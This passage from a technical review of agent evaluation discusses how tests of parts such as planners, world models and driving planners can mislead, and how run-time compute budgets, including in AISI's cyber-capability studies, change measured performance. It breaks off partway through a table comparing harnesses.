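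The world models of MR.Q and TD-MPC2 were similarly accurate. MR.Q had a smaller error in the planner's scores for action sequences in 11 of the 17 tasks. Yet planning lowered MR.Q's performance in 16 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's in 12. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, with scores of up to 1,000, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, although MR.Q's error was about a tenth of TD-MPC2's.

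Chang and colleagues trace the difference to how the agents train their value functions. The planner chooses the actions while the agent gathers training data, but the value function learns to match the target

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where

- r is the reward the agent received;
- γ is the discount factor;
- s′ is the situation that followed;
- π(s′) is the action that the policy, without the planner, would take there;
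- Q is the value function's own estimate for that action.

The training data record the results of the planner's actions, but the value function's target depends on the policy's actions. The value function therefore has to estimate the value of actions that the data do not cover, and nothing corrects overestimates. Using the planner to compute the targets would remove this mismatch, but would require 256 times as many searches under the default settings.

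With the planner added, MR.Q's value function overestimated the agent's future rewards in nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest in the one task where planning helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but still heavily in the five tasks where planning hurt its performance. To test whether overestimation explained the harm from planning, the researchers built MRS.Q, a version of MR.Q that trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and when the planner scores an action sequence.

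The remedy mostly worked. On the Gym tasks, where scores are relative to those of an older agent, MR.Q averaged 1.46 without planning, 0.67 with it and 1.54 after the repair. With two value functions instead of ten, the repaired agent's average fell by 0.63. On a benchmark of humanoids with hands, the corresponding averages were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.58. On the DeepMind Control Suite, however, the repaired agent scored 0.81, while MR.Q without planning scored 0.84. All the tasks involve continuous control with a planner that looks three steps ahead, so it is unclear whether the remedy would help a tree search. The measurement that tracked the benefit of planning compared the value estimates with the rewards the whole agent went on to earn, so evaluators could obtain it only by running the agent.

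An agent can perform poorly even when its parts are perfect. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. The planner draws 1,000 random action sequences and simulates them exactly. When it looks three steps ahead, it has a 63 percent chance of finding a sequence that stays on the chain, but when it looks ten steps ahead, the chance is about one in ten million. Taking the action with the highest value at each step, without any search, would always succeed.

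Several 2026 studies found similar mismatches in *latent* world models, which predict a compressed representation of the future instead of an image. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one such model, LeWorldModel, whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate version planned best and the other two did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so accuracy may not explain these results. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), examined why planning reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away. It concluded that the problem was the objective the planner used to score predicted futures, and that the model needed no improvement.

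Testing only a planner's scores can also underestimate the whole agent's performance. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) executed the action sequences that planners had considered and compared the results with the planners' scores. Planning succeeded even where the scores predicted the results poorly, because wide search and frequent replanning compensated for the errors. In one maze task, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent.

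### Planning during training and planning when acting

The gap between the policy and the whole agent also depends on what planning is used for. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero: setting the policy's learning targets, choosing actions while the agent gathers training data, and choosing actions when the finished agent is tested. They trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes, on eight tasks including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

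| Version | Search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| Data | one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from training. On the typical task, the policy alone kept about nine-tenths of the full agent's performance. But run-time search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Testing only the policy would have badly underestimated the full agent on those two tasks.

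Hamrick and colleagues changed parts of the finished agents. Replacing the learned world model with the real simulator raised the median score by only about two points. Replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without guidance from the policy, ruined performance even with the real simulator. With five passes in Sokoban, enough to try every available action once and pick the one with the highest value, the agent played substantially worse than its policy alone. The researchers suggest that the value function makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely chooses. If so, a single error figure cannot describe a value function's accuracy, because the same function can be accurate enough for one planner and useless for another.

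Ablations like these remain rare in robotics. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, found none that compared the closed-loop performance of an agent with a world model to that of a matched policy without one, separately for each ability.

### When the environment changes after training

Planning with an up-to-date simulator may not fully correct a policy trained in an older environment. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned world model raised scores slightly and then, with more passes, lowered them. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

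Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied a simpler case. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent to cross an 8×8 grid with two walls, each with one hole, and then moved the holes. The planner simulated the new maze exactly, so only the policy and the value function were out of date. When both holes switched sides, the standard search failed almost completely, and larger search budgets did not fix this.

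The old value function still gave a high value to the square beside the former hole, and walking into the wall there carried no penalty. Each wasted move lowered the estimate only through the discount factor of 0.95. After 14 such moves, the estimate would still be about half its original value, and the search had used its passes on moves that made no progress.

Tamassia and Böhmer left the networks unchanged but removed the planner's exploration bonus, kept the search tree from one move to the next, and blocked any branch that returned to a square already on its path. The new planner solved both reversed mazes with small budgets. Without the block on loops it scored close to zero, and even a tree of 512 positions never got past the wall. The mazes are tiny, have no randomness, and change only once, but the same networks with the same errors produced either a failing or a successful agent,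 depending on a few lines of search code.

### Driving planners in simulation

Recorded driving data is plentiful, which makes open-loop tests easy to run. Driving researchers call any program that chooses a car's path a planner, even if it compares no alternatives, and "driving planner" has that meaning here.

The nuPlan benchmark uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely the path a planner forecasts for itself over eight seconds matches the path the human driver took. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort, among other things, while the planner controls the car for 15 simulated seconds. In one version of the closed-loop test, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the second they react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to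 the car ahead.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score ranked driving planners in nearly opposite orders.

| Driving planner | How it chooses a path | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, reacting traffic | Closed-loop, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | small network that receives the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 | 50 |
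| IDM | follows the centreline at the speed the formula gives | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | simulates 15 variants of IDM and keeps the best | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned corrections beyond two seconds | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Replay of the human driver | none | 100 | 80 | 94 |

A network that received no information about other vehicles had the highest open-loop score among the driving planners. In one scene it predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. IDM chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, but it drove safely in closed loop.

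PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice that of PDM-Closed, yet the two drive identically. Their planned paths differ only after the first two seconds, and the simulated car's controller doesn't use that part of the path.

The closed-loop scores also have problems. PDM-Closed ranks its variants with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring method, which probably inflates its score. The replay of the human driver scores only 80 when the traffic reacts. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan team's own study, found the same pattern as Dauner and colleagues but warned that traffic driven by IDM may favour planners based on IDM. The effect is probably small, since IDM scores almost as well when the other vehicles replay recorded motion.

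Newer open-loop scores agree better with closed-loop results. NAVSIM, for example, checks a planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight driving planners tested on both NAVSIM and a closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive. They found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks' scores, where 1 means identical rankings. They found no significant correlation between closed-loop results and the older measure, distance from the human path, among seven planners.

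Some rankings still changed, with SafeDrive placing third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive despite having the best collision score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. NAVSIM's collision score was a weak predictor overall (0.45), perhaps because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5.

The best evidence for open-loop testing comes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compares models of one design trained with increasing amounts of compute. As their open-loop errors fell, so did their closed-loop failures. Every tenth of a second, each model sampled 128 possible paths, and a rule picked one that was close to the others and made good progress. The report attributes earlier disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop results to comparisons between models that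 differed in architecture, size and training objective. However, a run also counted as a failure if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver, so the closed-loop test partly rewarded imitation.

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) also varied the planner, pairing several predictors of other road users' movements with two planners in 50 difficult nuPlan scenes. The first planner considers only the most likely prediction, and the second prepares for several. With the first, a predictor that merely extrapolated each road user's current motion scored 0.697 out of 1, the same as a network with 65 million parameters. With the second, the extrapolating predictor scored 0.748 and the network 0.818, but a version of the network with 86 percent fewer parameters and slightly worse open-loop accuracy scored 0.850. The gap between the two networks is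 small for only 50 scenes, but the comparison does show that the value of a better predictor depended on the planner that used it.

### From simulation to the road

A closed-loop simulation still tests only part of the system, because a real car adds sensors, delays and people. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested one design at each stage. Their planner, built at the self-driving company Motional, uses tree search to find 100 promising speed profiles along the lane. A network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like one.

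The researchers compared the combined planner with three others: the tree search alone, DriveIRL, which applies the same kind of network to a fixed set of paths, and DriveIRL-Safe, which adds a filter against dangerous paths. After two rounds of simulation, they tested all four on public roads in Las Vegas for a total of 536 miles, with a safety driver ready to take over.

| Driving planner | Collisions, 7,051 nuPlan scenarios | Collisions, 134 sudden cut-ins in nuPlan | Front collisions, 717 simulations of the full system | Road miles per safety takeover |
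|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 1% | 31% | 4% | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 34% | 5% | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1% | 16% | 3% | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 19% | 3% | 17.9 |

The large nuPlan test did not distinguish the four planners. The cut-in tests, in which another car suddenly enters the lane, separated them into two pairs, but TreeIRL was clearly ahead only in the road test. Sharp braking, which reduces comfort, was less frequent with DriveIRL than with TreeIRL in the full simulation but more than twice as frequent per mile on the road.

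The road figures also need careful interpretation. TreeIRL's figure is based on about 15 takeovers in 268 miles. Safety drivers also take over when a manoeuvre looks dangerous, and later simulations showed that many of these takeovers were not needed to prevent a collision. Takeovers also involve hard braking, which Tomov and colleagues think explains most of the discomfort recorded for DriveIRL on the road.

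One fault appeared only when the researchers connected the parts. They tried two programs for smoothing the chosen path, one slow and thorough, the other fast. DriveIRL drove better with the slow one, but tree search on its own drove better with the fast one. Tomov and colleagues suspect a timing problem. Tree search produced several plans while the slow smoother was still working on one, and each new plan assumed that the car had already carried out the last. A request for gentle braking could therefore grow into an emergency stop, even if neither program was faulty.

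### What tests of the parts can establish

Tests of the parts are still worth running, partly because they are quick. Wang and colleagues report that closed-loop tests in one common simulator take hours per model and give results that vary from run to run, whereas open-loop tests are far faster and almost perfectly repeatable. A team can also test the parts before the rest of the agent exists. Tomov and colleagues used nuPlan, which leaves out most of the car's software, to choose the number of search passes and to eliminate three of seven driving planners before any were driven on a road.

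Changing one part at a time also helps to locate a fault. The most informative version replaces a learned part with a perfect one and reruns the whole agent. Bouzidi and colleagues gave their planners the recorded future movements of the traffic. The simpler planner still collided in 12 percent of scenes and the other in 2 percent, so better predictions alone would not have made the simpler one safe. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a robot's world model with the real simulator to separate prediction errors from the effect of the target's distance. It found that a world model could guide planning only when the target lay near the end of the trajectory the model imagined.

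Scores for a learned part can rank candidates that share a design if everything around the part stays fixed, as in Waymo's series. They are weak evidence for choosing between different designs, and requiring a minimum score can be harmful. For example, any open-loop threshold above 42 would have rejected PDM-Closed, which drove as well as anything Dauner and colleagues tested. A low score justifies rejecting a part only if the fault behind it would hurt the agent with any reasonable planner, as when a predictor fails to register pedestrians at all.

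An evaluator can check whether a learned part's score is informative by running several complete agents and seeing whether the score ranks them in the order of their actual performance. The evaluator needs to repeat the check whenever the planner, the distance to the goal or the environment changes, since changing any of these reversed or erased a ranking in the experiments above. For driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

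## Performance as a function of run-time compute

An agent usually performs better with a larger compute budget, even if its policy, planner and tools stay the same. Its performance is therefore a function of the budget, and a single score measures it at only one budget.

### Search and training in board games

An agent's performance can differ greatly between two levels of run-time compute. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points corresponds to winning odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 percent of games. The network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, at five seconds per move, the same network had a rating of 5,185, the highest in the tournament.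 Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full agent.

Every program in that tournament had five seconds per move, but the programs used different amounts of compute. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's machine-learning chips, while AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, used 48.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured playing strength between such points for Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using 64-node searches, then had some of the 9×9 models play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew.

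Jones also measured how far training and run-time compute can replace each other. With ten times as much training compute, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much run-time compute to play equally well, down to a minimum of a single-node search. Jones points out that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

A developer can use this exchange rate to work out when extra training saves money. Suppose training costs T and the agent's run-time compute would cost R over its lifetime. Ten times the training costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of R, so it saves money overall once R exceeds about 9.6T. The exchange rate also means that a weaker model with a large run-time budget can match a stronger one with a small budget. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a strong model at low run-time cost, someone with a weaker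 model may be able to get the same ability by spending more per task.

Jones's exchange rate comes from one game on small boards with an exact simulator, so it probably does not carry over to other tasks. But coding agents show a similar effect. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent could retry a software task until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The original model needed 13.57 million tokens per task to solve 60 percent of the tasks, and a version trained to recover from failed attempts needed 5.08 million. The comparison leaves out the compute used for that training, so it does not provide an exchange rate like Jones's.

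Extra run-time compute does not always make up for a weaker model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-cost models, given up to four times the budget of a single answer, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On tasks that involve operating several apps, Opus succeeded 92.5 percent of the time and the best low-cost configuration 51.2 percent. But on programming, the low-cost DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer, and Opus solved 93. A fourfold increase is small compared with the range of budgets in the Hex experiment, so a much larger budget might still close the gap on the app tasks.

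### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such curves for language-model agents in several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks. They used three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also included earlier results from two cybersecurity suites, one covering ten models and the other five.

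Each model ran five times on every task under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. (On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with partial credit, it reported the points earned.) In the second, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and the agent could continue. The cyber suites always had feedback.

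All the benchmark runs used the same simple harness. It summarised the earlier part of a run when the text grew too long for the model, allowed up to 999 answers, and stopped a run when a second language model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer. The researchers capped each run at 5 to 30 million tokens on the five benchmarks, and at 50 and 100 million on the cyber suites.

They summarise the results with a cumulative curve:

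S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · [κᵢ ≤ t]

where

- N is the number of runs;
- sᵢ is the score of run i, which is 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 otherwise (on HealthBench, the score of its best answer);
- κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score;
- [κᵢ ≤ t] is 1 if the run got there within t tokens, and 0 if not.

Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and two fail. Then the success rate S is 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 percent at 5 million and 60 percent at 10 million.

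To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope at the cap:

[y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Dividing the percentage-point gain from the last doubling of the budget by log10(2), about 0.30, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. If a curve rises from 60 percent at half the cap to 63 percent at the cap, its slope is 3/0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If that trend continued, a budget ten times the cap would give about 73 percent.

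McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as a plateau. That threshold is strict when there are few runs. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, each model made 60 runs per feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget therefore adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5, which is enough for the curve to count as still rising.

The table compares each cap with the budgets that published evaluations usually allow. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

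| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
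| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have a reported spread of about 10 or 11 points either way. A bigger budget added almost nothing on HealthBench because all six models reached a plateau within the usual budget. The gain on TerminalBench was small because the usual budget was already large, though all six curves were still rising at the cap. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. This is consistent with the table because the comparison starts from a much smaller budget.

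AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, since the agents had no tools. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit less well, since those agents also had no tools but still improved with extra compute.

Cybersecurity agents made some of their gains only at large token budgets. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study from March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as unsolved. The second suite,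 The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Comparing generations of models

Two models can have the same average score for different reasons. McFadyen and colleagues therefore split the improvement between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

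Suppose model A always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, while model B solves each of the ten half the time. Both average 50 percent on a single attempt. If an operator can run every task five times and recognise a success, A still solves 50 percent, but B solves 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent, so an attacker who can retry would prefer B.

Later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and were more reliable on five and more efficient on four. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The gains in reach were concentrated on harder tasks in mathematics, command-line work and cybersecurity.

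A fixed token budget can hide gains from extra compute, because harder tasks tend to need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. It found that tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a power-law exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These examples rise faster than the power law predicts, since even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Either way, longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

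AISI measured how the token budget affects its estimates of time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

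A small token cap can also help by keeping a test hard enough to compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, deliberately capped each task at 2.5 million tokens. The suite had too few hard tasks, so without the cap the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap understates the capability of every model, and of the newest ones most. The alternative is to write longer tasks, which AISI says it is doing.

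Budgets can also change which tasks look hard for a given model. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models. When the time limit increased from 45 to 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It improved most on the suite where it had done worst, and a different suite became its best. The agent had to test each task on the target model and adjust its difficulty, and 45 minutes was too short for that.

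### One long run or many short ones

An operator can use a given amount of compute on one long run (serial compute) or divide it among several independent runs (parallel compute). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by pass@k (at least one success in k runs), holding the total number of tokens constant.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
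|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 0.2 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 0.02 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

The first two percentage columns apply at each benchmark's cap. Parallel runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where an agent can reach an answer quickly. On the others, each run needed millions of tokens to make progress, so dividing a small budget among ten runs left every run too short. Newer models gained less from parallel runs, and on FrontierMath the three most recent did better with a single long run.

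The HealthBench result may be inflated. A language model marks the answers, and a run counts as a success if its best answer scores above 0.38. Measured against stronger judges, the marker's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. If an answer deserves 0.20, one run passes by luck about 23 percent of the time, but at least one of ten independent runs passes about 92 percent of the time. Because pass@10 keeps the best of ten results, the winner's curse applies even if errors in both directions cancel out on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue. The errors clustered on particular questions, so the real inflation is probably smaller than this. On Humanity's Last Exam, the marker wrongly accepted only about 1 answer in 2,000, too few to explain the gain there.

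Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, offer a rule for choosing between the two, using independent attempts as a baseline. If one person makes n attempts at a task and another makes m, all equally good on average and with no ties, then each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first person therefore has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m). These odds of n to m correspond to an Elo lead of 400·log10(n/m) points, so ten times as many independent attempts give a 400-point lead on any task. Jones had noticed the same pattern in Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games.

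Liu and colleagues then ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as optimising code, with up to 100 million tokens per session, and rated the best solution so far at each budget. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Later, all of them fell below that rate on the combined results, which means that starting again would have used the tokens better than continuing. On one puzzle about packing shapes, Liu and colleagues used the point where the rate fell below 400 to decide how to split 100 million tokens. Three parallel sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

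An intermediate arrangement also did best in a study of agent teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a model a budget of 100 agents on each of 12 long tasks. On 10 of the tasks, ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 agents working alone. They also did better than one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried that arrangement.

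These comparisons all assume a reliable way to recognise the best attempt. Yang and colleagues measured what happens without one. They had five models each write three candidate programs for each of 100 programming tasks. When each model read its own candidates and picked one, 376 of the 500 submitted programs were correct. When the harness picked the candidate that passed the most examples in the task description, 453 were correct, and the cost was 12 to 49 percent lower.

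Part of the difference arose because the harness submitted nothing when the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available candidate in those cases would have recovered 61 correct programs without extra compute, turning a loss of 8.6 points relative to a single answer into a gain of 3.6. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the loss as a limit on the model.

### Feedback, stopping and cost

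On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised success by 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Many users who ask expert questions don't know the answers and can't give this feedback, so the larger gain is a poor guide to what they would get. Feedback is more realistic where the task supplies it. For example, a coding agent can run tests, and an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

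The no-feedback figures also overstate success, because S(t) credits a run for any correct answer, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro. Because any correct answer counts, S(t) can never decrease, so it cannot show when a model's behaviour gets worse with longer reasoning. To measure what users receive, an evaluator should plot the score of the answer the agent would give if it stopped at each budget.

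Reading S(t) at a small budget also assumes that the agent would have acted the same way if that budget had been its limit. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may explore for 5 million before answering, so it would look incapable at 3 million.

A flat curve may only mean that the agents stopped working. In the no-feedback condition, 92 to 100 percent of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended before reaching the cap because the agent repeated itself. A better harness might have got more out of the remaining tokens. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of circuit design, varied the model's reasoning effort. At the two highest settings, extending the time from two hours to six raised the pass rate by 10 and 6 points. At the three lower settings it made no difference, and at the lowest, the agent made its last change to the circuit within the first hour in every failed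 run.

Measuring a whole curve costs more than measuring one point. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive just under $60. Five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI found that success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each equal gain costs about twice as much as the last.

Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants cheap successes. It is less suitable for finding the limits of a model, because a few very hard tasks may become solvable only at much larger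 budgets.

Adaptive testing can cut the number of runs by ending repeated tests once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI's tool for doing this. In nine trials, the tool removed 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It stops less readily when success rates fall below 1 percent, where stopping early could miss a rare success. The trials used question-answering and writing benchmarks, so the savings on long agent runs may differ. Adaptive testing also doesn't reduce the compute used by each run, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

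Evaluators would save more compute if they could predict performance at large budgets from performance at small ones. In Hex, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and accurately predicted the strength of an agent with larger searches.

Predictions for language models are riskier. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of compute per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were probably of the first kind, and Tillman thinks developers have only recently begun to master the second. *FC-SWE* gives a small example of the second kind. Its agent trained with at most two attempts per task, but its success rate rose from 52.8 percent with two attempts to 70.7 percent with eleven. Outside evaluators rarely know how much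 compute per task a model used in training, so they cannot tell where a curve fitted to low-compute runs might flatten.

Until such predictions are reliable, a curve that is still rising at the compute cap gives only a lower bound on the agent's performance. An evaluator can conclude that the agent solves at least 63 percent of the tasks, but not that it would fail the other 37 percent with more compute. For the same reason, a rising curve cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

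### What a report should state

Published results often lack the details needed to compare them. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 69 percent reported no token budget, 77 percent no time limit and 93 percent no limit on the number of turns. More than half did not report the number of runs per task.

Even a stated token budget can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and writes or receives 2,000 new tokens in each, for a total of 100,000. If it rereads everything so far at every turn, it processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. One report could list this run as 100,000 tokens and another as 2.55 million.

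Another evaluator could compare or repeat a result if the report gave:

- the unit of compute, and whether it includes reread input, reasoning, and any model that selects or judges answers;
- every limit on a run (tokens, turns, time, money), the reasoning-effort setting, and the share of runs that each limit ended;
- the harness's rules for summarising long runs and for stopping early;
- the feedback the agent received, and whether the score counts its first, last or best answer;
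- the number of runs per task, how many ran in parallel, and how the operator chose among them;
- the curve over the whole range of budgets, its slope at the cap, and the tokens the agents actually used.

An agent's actual compute use matters as well as its allowance, because agents with the same allowance can use very different amounts. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.478 with 34.5 million. Reporting only the scores would leave out that the lower-scoring agent used about three times as many tokens.

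A report with room for only one performance result can still state the compute budget in the same sentence. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

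## Telling the model's contribution from the harness's

AISI's time horizon estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes with a token budget, but it also depends on the harness AISI used. Another harness with the same budget might have produced a longer or shorter time horizon. To know how much of a result to credit to the model, an evaluator has to decide what the score should measure, then vary the harness as well as the model.

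### Three things a score can describe

A score for a language-model agent can describe the model, the deployed agent, or the strongest agent that someone could build from the model.

The model's own performance is its average performance across the harnesses people might reasonably use with it. A language model needs a harness to act as an agent, so we can only estimate this average from a sample of harnesses. It is the right measure for a company choosing a model to run in a harness it will write itself, and for researchers testing whether a new training method worked, because a good result that depended on one particular harness would mislead them both.

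Customers buy the deployed agent and bear the consequences when it fails. An evaluator can measure its performance directly. Anyone deciding whether to release or buy a particular product should test that product.

The strongest agent is the best that anyone could get out of the model by improving its harness, prompts or tools, within some limit on effort. This matters most for dangerous abilities. A criminal who can call a model through its API or download its weights can replace the harness, so a low score in the developer's own harness is weak evidence that the model is safe. The definition limits effort because a government can do more engineering than a lone amateur.

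The same data can lead to different answers depending on which of these targets evaluators choose. Suppose they run models X and Y in harnesses A and B and get these success rates, in percent.

| | Harness A | Harness B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 70 | 60 |
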